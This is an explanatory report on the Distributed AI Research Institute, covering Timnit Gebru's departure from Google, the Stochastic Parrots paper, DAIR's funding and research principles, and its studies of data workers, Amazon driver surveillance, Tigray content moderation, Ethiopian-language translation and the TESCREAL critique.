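# The DAIR Institute: community-rooted research on the harms of AI

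## What is the DAIR Institute, who pays for it and how does it work?

The Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, is a nonprofit that studies how artificial intelligence affects people who have little say over it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched it on December 2, 2021, a year after her departure from Google. Its researchers include engineers, sociologists, a former Amazon delivery driver and a radio journalist who negotiates the release of kidnapped refugees. In a DAIR post marking the institute's second anniversary in December 2023, Gebru wrote that they came from 14 countries on three continents.

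The institute calls its approach community-rooted research, meaning that the questions and the data should come from the people a technology affects, and the benefits should go back to them. Many of those people are data workers, whom companies pay to label, collect, check or moderate the data that AI systems and platforms depend on. A data worker may spend all day marking objects in photographs or doing content moderation, which means deciding which posts break a platform's rules and should come down. DAIR also works on African languages that commercial AI handles badly.

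DAIR also has a view on where AI should go. Several leading companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most tasks, though definitions vary. Gebru opposes the push for generality and wants researchers to work "context by context, community by community", as she put it in a lecture covered in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL. DAIR still describes AI as potentially beneficial, but "not always the solution". A version of the same statement from 2025 or later, on the page *Data for Change*, changes this to "seldom the solution".

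### The Stochastic Parrots paper and the exit from Google

Gebru earned a doctorate at Stanford, worked on algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research and joined Google in 2018. She was already well known for a study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and made almost no errors on white men. At Google she led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and Mitchell wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily M. Bender and several others.

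A language model learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, or the next word from the words so far. A large language model has a huge network and learns from a vast amount of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 570 gigabytes of data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big.

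They began with the environmental harm of training models. One widely cited estimate put the emissions of a single training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure is extreme because it includes an automated search through many possible designs. An ordinary training run of Google's BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The more durable point is that people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the damage from a warming climate, while nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

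OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. For GPT-3, the company filtered a much larger crawl of the web by picking out pages that resembled the GPT-2 set, so a skew in one model's data could pass to the next. The collections had also grown too large for anyone to document after the fact. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget covers.

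The title comes from the claim that a language model has access only to the form of language, so it stitches together sequences of words by probability "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the meaning themselves and therefore trust fluent text too easily. They cite a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Whether language models understand anything is the most contested part of the paper, which drew on models from 2018 to early 2021. The case about data does not depend on this question, because a skewed and undocumented training set is a problem either way.

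Google's managers told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the full text of two emails giving the two sides' accounts of what followed. Gebru, writing to an internal list for women in the company's AI division and their allies, said she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had alerted the policy and public relations staff before writing began. She was then called to a meeting at a few hours' notice, and her manager's manager gave her about a week to withdraw the paper. She could not find out who had objected, and her manager was allowed only to read the criticism aloud from a confidential document. She urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, because no leader was held accountable for the results.

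Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers thought it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean wrote that Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being given the names of everyone consulted, and said that if they weren't met, she would leave and work out an end date. Google accepted what Dean called her decision to resign.

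Gebru says Google fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote on Twitter in a post that Information Age reproduced; she had asked for conditions and meant to continue the discussion after a holiday. She told Fortune (2020) that her managers had ended her employment at once over the message to the women's list. An email from the manager Megan Kacholia, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, supports her account. Kacholia accepted the resignation but wrote that the job should end "faster than your email reflects", because the message was inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Dean was right that Gebru had offered to resign, but "fired" is the better word because she had offered to leave later and on certain terms, and Google ended her job immediately over the message.

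Dean's scientific objection is harder to judge, because Google reviewed a draft and the public has the version of March 2021. That version does discuss smaller, compressed models and research on energy efficiency. The dispute also shows in its author list, where Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and three other collaborators are missing. Bender (2021) names them as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides. Google dismissed Mitchell too, a few months after Gebru. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru doubted that the paper would have attracted much attention without the dispute. She also said that she expected large technology companies to blacklist her, and that she no longer wanted to reform them from inside.

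### Staff and fellows

Four of DAIR's senior people came from Google: Gebru, the sociologist Alex Hanna, the engineer Dylan Baker and Nyalleng Moorosi, who was among the first employees of Google's research lab in Africa. DAIR's team page listed Hanna as director of research in November 2025, and no successor has come to light since. *Data for Change* lists Milagros Miceli as research lead. She is a sociologist who studies the working conditions of data workers, and TIME magazine put her on its 2025 list of influential people in AI.

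The team page lists two dozen people, counting students, outside academics and advisers. Among the fellows are Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver; Krystal Kauffman, who does small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and leads an organisation of its workers; Asmelash Teka Hadgu, co-founder of Lesan, a company that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages; and Meron Estefanos, the refugee advocate. Many of them hold jobs elsewhere by design. The "Distributed" in DAIR's name refers partly to geography, but Gebru also wants the institute to strengthen other organisations and let people stay where they already live and work.

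In its second year the institute produced 15 papers, book chapters, opinion pieces and reports. It also makes a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which Hanna and Bender host. *Data for Change* sorts the institute's projects into four groups. The largest group, with nine projects, exposes harms and counters hype, while six projects deal with alternative technologies. Gebru, the institute's founder, wanted to spend more of her energy on building things, but she wrote in 2023 that there were too many fires to put out.

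### Money

DAIR began under the fiscal sponsorship of Code for Science and Society, a nonprofit that gives new projects a legal and administrative home so that they can receive grants. Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as launch funders but gives no amounts. *Corporate Ethics Counterbalance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the four grants at $3 million in total. This is the best available figure, but it is second-hand and not broken down by funder.

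MacArthur has disclosed more about its later support. Its grant page, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, lists $800,000 in 2025 for one year and ten months, or roughly $436,000 a year. The recipient is listed as DAIR in Oakland, California, so the institute may no longer need a sponsor to receive money. MacArthur has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023, presumably including the 2025 grant. DAIR's annual spending remains unclear because these figures cover only one funder.

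Nearly all of this is general operating support, which the institute can spend as it sees fit. Such grants give a funder little control over individual projects, but they don't oblige it to renew, which worries Gebru. In the anniversary post she predicted that DAIR would eventually take a stand that displeased someone powerful in philanthropy, putting everyone's job at risk, not only hers. She had reason to worry, because DAIR had just published a statement on the war in Gaza, which Gebru calls a genocide, and few technology organisations had done the same. An interviewer in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* raised an older difficulty, that much philanthropic money comes from technology executives.

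She responded by looking for other income. She told the magazine that DAIR was exploring services it might sell, possibly including audits of algorithms, but had no concrete plans. In the anniversary post, DAIR promised a pilot over the following two years and asked readers for tips. Little seems to have come of it. DAIR says on its website that it is still "figuring out" services, and the 2025 money on record is another foundation grant. Until it finds other income, DAIR needs the continued support of a few foundations to stay independent of technology companies.

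On September 30, 2026, the Swedish foundation Right Livelihood named Gebru one of four recipients of its annual award, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to its *2026 Announcement* (2026). The prize is one million kronor, or about 88,000 euros, according to Demokraatti's *Postimerkkikeräilijän säätiö palkitsi tekoälytutkijan* (2026). The award goes to Gebru personally, and even if she gave all of it to DAIR, it would equal only a fraction of what MacArthur provides in a year.

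### Seven principles

One of the first things DAIR did was agree on seven principles for its research, which Baker and Wee (2024) turned into an illustrated booklet, *Towards truly community-centered research*. The main target is the "parachuting" researcher, who drops into a community, takes its knowledge and claims the credit.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it rules out in practice |
|---|---|---|
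| Community | People with first-hand experience of a technology's harms drive the research | Outsiders who collect data and leave |
| Trust and time | Relationships that outlast a single project | Contact that stops once the paper is out |
| Knowledge production | Respect for what organisers and workers know | Treating only academic work as evidence |
| Redistribution | A share of money, credit and opportunities for collaborators | Unpaid help that builds someone else's career |
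| Accountability | Regular feedback from collaborators and peers | Findings that the people concerned cannot obtain or challenge |
| Interrogating power | Scrutiny of decision makers and technology elites | Studying only the people at the bottom |
| Imagination | Room to think beyond existing systems | Taking today's products as inevitable |

Estefanos's position is an example of redistribution. Gebru said at Stanford that a researcher would normally extract Estefanos's knowledge of refugees and surveillance and publish it under their own name. At DAIR, Estefanos is a salaried fellow, and her name goes on the work.

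The booklet presents the principles as questions, such as "How are we compensating community collaborators?", and explicitly not as rules. This makes them easy to adapt. But DAIR sets no minimum that a project must meet, so it is hard to fail them, and a finished study is a better test of how DAIR works.

### A worked example: mapping spatial apartheid

South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of the cities and into townships, on small plots at the edge of town. Parliament repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but the old boundaries are still clearly visible from the air, where dense grids of township houses sit next to green, spacious suburbs. Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, wanted to know how these neighbourhoods have changed since then, and whether a computer could track the change across a whole country. The project predates the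 institute and grew out of a master's thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, *Using satellite images and computer vision* (Sefala, 2020).

The main obstacle was the official data from South Africa's statistics agency, which assigns a land use to each small area of the country but puts townships and suburbs in the same category, "formal residential". Those labels hide the distinction that apartheid created. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers recovered it.

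The team recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in the country's nine provinces. Each student went through all 1,655 places in the mixed category and marked those they believed to be townships, often after asking relatives or other residents. A place counted as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one did and Wikipedia or a similar source agreed. The team then took a map of all 12.5 million buildings in the country in 2011, drew a small circle around each one and gave it the label of the area it stood in. They labelled land without buildings as background.

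To check the labels, they trained an image-recognition model on part of the data and looked at where it went wrong. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because most of South Africa is empty land and a model can score well by guessing the commonest label. The team therefore also used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pixels on which model and labels agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With the official land-use areas alone, the model reached 61% accuracy but a kappa of only 0.015. Working backwards, chance would have produced about 60%, so the model had learned almost nothing. Adding the buildings raised kappa to 0.63. Merging twelve land uses into four classes (wealthy, non-wealthy, nonresidential and background) brought it to 0.76, with 96% accuracy. These scores measure agreement with the team's labels, so a township that the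 students had missed would not show up as an error.

The finished dataset holds 6,768 satellite images from 2006 to 2017. The 550 images from 2011 are labelled and cover the whole country. Sefala and colleagues point out that an American conservation group had spent $1.3 million on labelling an area about a seventh the size.

The project's findings about apartheid's legacy are more tentative. The team applied a model to 2017 images of Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg, and compared the result with 2011. About 60% of the vacant land that developers had built on had become wealthy neighbourhoods, and about 30% had become non-wealthy ones. Other research on the province also found that formal, well-off housing dominated new construction. But the team had no 2017 labels to measure errors against, and the images from the two years differed in resolution. The model classed only about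 45% of the wealthy pixels of 2011 as still wealthy six years later, an implausibly large change that is probably due in large part to misclassification. The classes are also crude, since "wealthy" includes every farm building and a rich household in a township counts as non-wealthy. The lasting contribution is the dataset and the method, which Gebru considers the kind of work that machine learning conferences are reluctant to publish.

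Access is free for non-commercial purposes, inside or outside universities, but users must submit a request form to DAIR. Sefala and colleagues wanted to keep the images away from insurers and lenders who might penalise poor neighbourhoods, and from the police and military. In 2023 they also deposited a version with ICPSR, a social science archive, as *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge Data*.

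Of DAIR's own principles, the project best meets those on community and knowledge production. Sefala comes from Lebowakgomo, a township in Limpopo province, and the labels depend on local people's memories of what the state had failed to record. The project examines a government's policy and its consequences, which fits the demand to interrogate power. The team also spent two years refining the data, but more of that time went to images and labels than to relationships with residents.

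There is less evidence of redistribution and accountability. The ten students made more than 16,000 judgements, yet they are not among the five authors, and the paper has no information on whether anyone paid them. Township residents answered questions through the students, but no residents' organisation appears to have helped choose the research question, and the request form gives residents no say over who receives images of their streets. When the paper appeared, the researchers still only hoped to work with policymakers to desegregate neighbourhoods, the step most likely to bring residents some benefit. The listed funding includes a research award and computing credits from Google, alongside a South African state scholarship, a prize from the chipmaker Nvidia and support from DAIR itself.

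## What has DAIR found about workers, surveillance and African languages?

The ten students who labelled South Africa's townships did not co-author that study. In DAIR's research on data workers, however, the workers choose the research question, interview their colleagues and are named as authors unless they need to stay anonymous.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Miceli leads this project, which pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. Its name comes from a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx put to French workers in 1880, believing that only they could fully describe their conditions. Twenty-five data workers from Syria, Lebanon, Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Germany, France and Spain took part between 2023 and 2025. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) explains that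 the organisers asked each worker for 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months. They paid €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level academic researcher in Germany, so each worker earned between €1,750 and €2,450 for a full inquiry.

The organisers trained the workers in research methods and gave each an adviser. The workers then chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and managed a budget for paying those colleagues and any illustrators or translators. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication. The workers made 21 pieces, including podcasts, comics, documentaries and written reports, and they own them.

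Data workers often complain about pay. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) cites press investigations which found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for sorting descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse for ChatGPT, while American contractors got $15 for similar tasks. Workers also lose money because some employers don't pay for training or overtime, and some platforms reject finished work or hold back earnings until they reach a minimum sum.

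One of the written reports, by F. B. Gebrekidan, is about content moderators in Africa, many of whom developed mental health problems and drug dependency because of the job. Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated posts for Meta through the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women there about sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. Revisiting these stories distressed her so much that the organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other participants.

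Three moderators in Germany who check Facebook and Instagram posts for the Canadian company Telus Digital named both Telus and Meta in a podcast, although they had signed strict secrecy agreements. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices, and they spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. They also complained on the podcast that their trade union had offered them no legal protection.

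Some of this led to action. Miceli read a letter from the German moderators at a European Parliament hearing, and Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who works for several platforms from Colombia, testified there. The most concrete result came from Ranta's interviews, in which she learned that former colleagues were stranded in Nairobi without jobs or money for the journey home. A fund that she and the organisers helped set up paid for 11 women's passports and tickets. Miceli and colleagues say the findings have informed policymakers, but they do not attribute any change in law or company contracts to the project.

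The Data Workers' Inquiry explains in *Our Methodology* that it recruits only people who already belong to a union, works council, community or advocacy organisation, so its participants are not a cross-section of data workers. They probably have more grievances than average. The bias could also run the other way, because workers in the worst jobs may be too frightened or scattered to organise. Even this small group disagreed about a good deal. One participant favoured free-market policies and criticised socialism, to the organisers' discomfort, and labellers on gig platforms thought content moderators had it easier.

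This approach can be defended on the grounds that outsiders have no list of data workers from which to draw a random sample. Companies pass the work through subcontractors and forbid employees to talk about it, so researchers may only be able to learn about it from workers who already trust them. The accounts should therefore be taken seriously as evidence that these practices exist, but they don't show how common the practices are. Each inquiry asked different questions, so nobody can combine the 21 works to find what share of data workers go unpaid for training or develop trauma.

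### Driven Down: Amazon's delivery drivers

In October 2025 DAIR released *Driven Down*, a report on Amazon's drivers by Adrienne Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas. Williams is not a neutral observer, since she drove for Amazon and then became a labour organiser who, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Adrienne Williams*, worked to shut down Amazon warehouses. A survey by other researchers lends some support to what DAIR heard about Amazon's drivers.

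Most of Amazon's van drivers work for outside contractors, which hire, manage and fire them, while Amazon supplies the route and much of the technology. Rosenblum's opinion piece *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026) describes the start of a shift. The driver logs in to the Flex app by facial recognition and gets a list of every package in delivery order. A second app, Mentor, scores the driver for hard braking, sharp turns and speeding. Netradyne's AI cameras record the road and the cab, and flag behaviour such as yawning. Other sensors check things like seatbelts.

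Drivers' unpaid work comes mainly from Mentor. When the app records an infraction, it can assign the driver a training exercise, known as homework, to complete off the clock. Williams and Miceli call this wage theft, and report that drivers who ignore the homework can lose their jobs. They argue that drivers also work unpaid because recordings of their behaviour help train the systems that monitor them. They also suspect Netradyne of using the footage to build maps for self-driving vehicles. The company's chief executive has boasted of analysing a billion minutes of driving video and mapping American roads in 3D, but that doesn't establish who uses the maps or for what.

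A slide on DAIR's *Worker surveillance and wage theft* lists losses of $1,875 to $7,800 from Mentor and $2,500 to $2,600 from stand-up meetings. It gives no time period or calculation for these figures. If they are yearly, the top Mentor figure is $150 a week, or several hours of homework. Some drivers may have that much, but it is hard to believe that a typical driver does.

The interviews are more persuasive about how the devices misjudge events on the road. Wilkins retells several of them in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*, with the drivers' names changed. A driver called Pablo braked hard because a truck was coming towards him in his own lane. His manager cleared him based on the camera footage, but his Mentor score still fell from 850 to about 650, and the manager didn't know how to restore it. Another driver, Madeline, said that drivers slam on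 the brakes at yellow lights, whatever is behind them, because the camera penalises them for running a red. Johnny, the driver in the headline, lost his job after a sensor recorded him seven times without a seatbelt. He says he was wearing it and that the sensors across the fleet were faulty.

Johnny's account is one-sided because neither Amazon nor the contractor gives its version. Pablo's is stronger because two devices recorded the same event and produced opposite results. In *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others*, Muldowney and Hanna (2025) go further and conclude that the apps make drivers and the public less safe because drivers rush and skip breaks to keep up. Interviews can show how that might happen, but supporting the conclusion requires crash data, ideally from before and after the cameras were installed. Neither Muldowney and Hanna nor Wilkins says how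 many drivers were interviewed.

The Shift Project (2025), a research group at Harvard, collected data on wages, hours, benefits and surveillance from delivery and warehouse workers at Amazon, UPS and FedEx. In its account of the results, the Harvard Kennedy School lists relentless surveillance, hunger and housing insecurity as problems for workers' well-being. This fits what the drivers in DAIR's research describe, but it is too general to settle the more serious accusation that they do unpaid homework.

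Amazon says the cameras are for safety. When Williams criticised Mentor, the company told The Intercept (2020) that it required the app only on the delivery devices it provided for the job. Amazon does not seem to have replied publicly to *Driven Down*.

The report's first recommendation is to hold Amazon directly responsible for the drivers. Its other recommendations include human review of routes and customer complaints, and strict limits on surveillance. In 2023 drivers at the contractor Battle-Tested Strategies joined the Teamsters union while Amazon was ending its business with the firm, and they then fought a long legal battle to prove that Amazon was legally their employer too. Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026) describes the contracting system as a liability shield that also spares Amazon from negotiating with drivers. The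 Shift Project also found that Amazon had cut ties with contractors whose drivers tried to unionise, which is one reason drivers speak to researchers under false names.

### Judging posts about the war in Tigray

The Data Workers' Inquiry presents content moderators as people harmed by their job. A separate DAIR study examines whether moderators have the knowledge and authority to do their job well. It covers the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, when calls for violence spread widely on social media. Ethiopians speak an estimated 100 languages, and Facebook's safety systems supported two of them, according to leaked company documents mentioned in allAfrica's *Ethiopia*.

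Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and 12 co-authors, among them Gebru, Miceli, Estefanos and Gebrekidan, published the study in 2025 as *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. They used keywords to collect 5.5 million posts about the war from Twitter, now X, and drew a sample of 340. Seven annotators labelled the sample over four months. They were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*. They included journalists, activists and former moderators, and worked from a rulebook based on X's policies on hate and violence. The researchers limited the reading to about an hour a week to protect the annotators from distress.

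The annotators first labelled posts separately, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that they disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after discussion. The researchers also found that in 51% of cases, the label that came out of the meetings differed from the one a simple majority vote would have produced.

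A word can be harmless in one dialect and an insult in another, so the annotators needed more than fluency. Journalists were better at spotting misinformation, while activists recognised slurs against particular communities that others missed. The annotators found new dehumanising words that the rulebook didn't cover. Knowing the context could deepen their disagreements, and they found it especially hard to decide whether a post was dehumanising.

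The researchers compared this with commercial practice by interviewing 15 people who had moderated posts for a large platform through an outsourcing company. The company had tested their cultural knowledge with questions about public figures and political events, which anyone could look up. It sometimes gave them posts in languages or dialects they didn't know. It settled disagreements by majority vote, which on posts about an ethnic war favours whichever group has more moderators voting. Moderators who objected to a label or a rule had little influence, because the platform's representatives made the final decision.

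The case for discussion is strong, but annotators can agree on a wrong label, and there was no independent answer key to check against. Sometimes one annotator persuaded the others, and that person may have known more or may just have been more forceful. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the 71% is not adjusted for chance agreement. It also depends on how many people label each post and how many categories they have, so comparing it with the disagreement rate in another study would be a mistake.

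The small, hand-picked panel raises a different concern here than in the studies of workers. The researchers needed expertise that an average group of Ethiopians would not have had. But seven people with other loyalties in the war might have chosen different labels, and a second panel would have shown how much the outcome depends on who takes part. The interviews with former moderators are a better example of uncovering what companies hide, since outsiders rarely learn how an outsourcing firm tests its recruits or overrules them.

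The panel is also slow. At 340 posts every four months, it would need more than 5,000 years to review the full collection. Platforms could use such panels for the hardest cases and for keeping the rulebook current, and leave routine decisions to ordinary moderators. X did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked it about the findings.

### Translation by Lesan and the Huniki Federation

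Amharic and Tigrinya are also hard to translate with software. Both are low-resource languages, meaning they have too little digital text for the usual AI training methods to work well. In 2021 the Tigrinya Wikipedia had 217 articles. Lesan, a company co-founded by DAIR fellow Asmelash Teka Hadgu, set out to find text that web crawlers can't reach.

Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021) describe the process in *Lesan*. Media companies, libraries and archives supply books and magazines that exist in two languages. Software built for the Ethiopic script turns the scanned pages into text, and an editing step corrects misread letters and words. To match sentences across the two languages, one model estimates how likely an English sentence is as a translation of a Tigrinya one, a second model does the reverse, and Lesan combines the two scores to decide whether the sentences are a pair. Lesan trains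 its translation model on these pairs, then on artificial pairs created through back translation, in which software translates ordinary text from one language into the other.

Working with partners has advantages over scraping alone, because developers know where the text came from, can ask permission to use it, and get material that never went online. But Lesan also scrapes news, blogs, and religious and legal sites. Hadgu and colleagues describe partnerships but don't mention paying the people who wrote or translated the text, so their paper doesn't show what paid, community-sourced data adds.

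The MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, says that Lesan outperforms Google and Microsoft. The evaluation behind such claims dates from December 2021, the month DAIR opened. Experts picked 20 short news stories and scored each translation from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent), without knowing which system had produced it. The table gives the average scores for whole stories. The last column divides Lesan's lead by its standard error, a measure of how far the lead could vary by chance. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ for the two systems, this is roughly

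SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 20),

assuming 20 independent stories in each direction. A ratio below about 2 is weak evidence of a real difference.

| Direction | Lesan | Best rival | Lead | Lead ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.71 | Google, 2.54 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| English to Amharic | 3.17 | Google, 2.88 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.86 | Microsoft, 1.85 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.77 | Microsoft, 1.44 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
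| English to Tigrinya | 2.19 | Microsoft, 2.17 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.63 | Microsoft, 1.89 | 0.74 | 4.3 |

Lesan came first in all six directions, but only two of the leads are clear on this rough test. All the systems translated the same stories, so comparing them story by story might give a clearer result. By the same test, Lesan tied with Microsoft on translation into Tigrinya, and both systems' translations still need small corrections. That is awkward for Lesan, which says it aims to open the web to people who can't read it in their own language. Hadgu and colleagues claim that Lesan beats Google and Microsoft in all six directions, but they compared it with Google only between Amharic and English. They also ran the evaluation themselves, though they released the data so that others could check it.

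Even so, it was impressive that Lesan, a small company, matched or beat two of the world's largest in 2021. DAIR cites such examples to argue for building AI for defined tasks. It also wants to extend the approach through the Huniki Federation, which brings together groups working on African languages. The 2021 scores are for Lesan alone, so they are not evidence about the federation's other members.

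The test also cannot show that Lesan is still ahead, because it predates ChatGPT and today's general models can translate too. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) still lists the shortage of paired sentences as a major barrier, and notes that models can confuse Tigrinya with Amharic because the two share a script. But it addresses these problems by adapting large multilingual models such as NLLB to Tigrinya, with a custom tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model). Local data may therefore be most useful for improving a large model, which would support DAIR's argument for careful data collection more than its preference for small systems. To claim a lead today, Lesan would need a new blind test against current general models, with independent judges and with Google included for Tigrinya.

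## What is the TESCREAL argument, and does it hold?

DAIR favours small tools with a clear job, such as Lesan's translation software, partly because Gebru distrusts the opposite kind of system and the ideas behind it. She and Torres set out their reasons in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. Torres spent years in one of the movements that the paper attacks. The argument of Gebru and Torres has six steps:

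1. Eugenics, the project of improving the human stock, gave rise to transhumanism.
2. Six other ideologies grew up around transhumanism, and all seven share people, money and aims.
3. These ideologies motivate the companies that are racing to build AGI.
4. The prejudices of the old eugenicists persist in the movement, and its products harm marginalised groups.
5. AGI has no defined task, so nobody can test it properly and it is inherently unsafe.
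6. Researchers should build well-scoped systems instead, each for a defined task and setting, so that one can say what the system should do and test whether it does.

The claim that general systems cannot be tested does not depend on the historical claims about eugenics. A reader can accept either without accepting the other.

### The seven ideologies

In a 2023 conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym began as shorthand because the draft kept stalling on lists of affiliations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with a leading Cosmist and helped to found longtermism. The table draws on that conversation and on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an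 illustrated guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | A link to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically, perhaps until they become "posthuman" | Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit through technology and free markets | Its institute, which opened in 1988, was the first organised transhumanist group |
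| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will outstrip humanity and break history in two | An Extropian coined the word in 1991 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, who wrote its manifesto, also co-edited the first book on AGI |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should | Eliezer Yudkowsky, an Extropian in the 1990s, founded its main blog, LessWrong |
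| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Its central organisation shared offices with Bostrom's institute |
| Longtermism | Our effects on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else | Bostrom, one of its founders, also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |

Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. In longtermist arithmetic, an action that lowers the probability of human extinction by p therefore adds p × 10⁵⁸ expected lives. Even if p is 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small to measure, the result is ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Gebru and Torres object that such calculations make almost any present harm look trivial, and they quote Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

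### Does an idea's ancestry discredit it?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that the paper draws on leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting on money, and historical scholarship. The history starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template.

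The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics. Its methods are genetic engineering and other technologies that could change a person within one generation, and its advocates want individuals to choose them freely.

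The link to Huxley is solid, but he is not the only source. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another root. Anita Say Chan's 2025 book *Predatory Data* connects eugenics to the technology industry through the eugenicists' methods of collecting data and making predictions. Gebru and Torres joined her to discuss the book at the research institute Data & Society. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about Gebru and Torres, tracing their own rhetoric about end times to twentieth-century arguments over Christian theology and determinism.

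The history of an idea can't settle whether it is right. Galton also did pioneering work on correlation, which researchers across the political spectrum use. The history matters if later ideas kept what was wrong with the earlier ones, and the worst of first-wave eugenics was that states ranked people by worth and used force on those they ranked lowest. Transhumanists reject the use of force. Torres replies that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, which could happen if, for example, children whose parents refused enhancements were unable to compete. That is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on Huxley's membership in the Eugenics Society.

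### One movement or several?

The paper documents the overlap among leaders well, but that overlap is weaker evidence about everyone else. Gebru conceded in the 2023 conversation that rationalists and effective altruists do not have to be transhumanists. Throughout the bundle, she finds a habit of maximising some quantity, usually happiness or value. Torres added that one can belong to these movements without being a utilitarian, though many early transhumanists were sympathetic to utilitarianism.

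The disagreement over AI itself is the harder case. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, and he wants an indefinite halt. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths. Torres told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that such fights are family disputes, vicious but among people "who share most everything else". On this view, the two camps want the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

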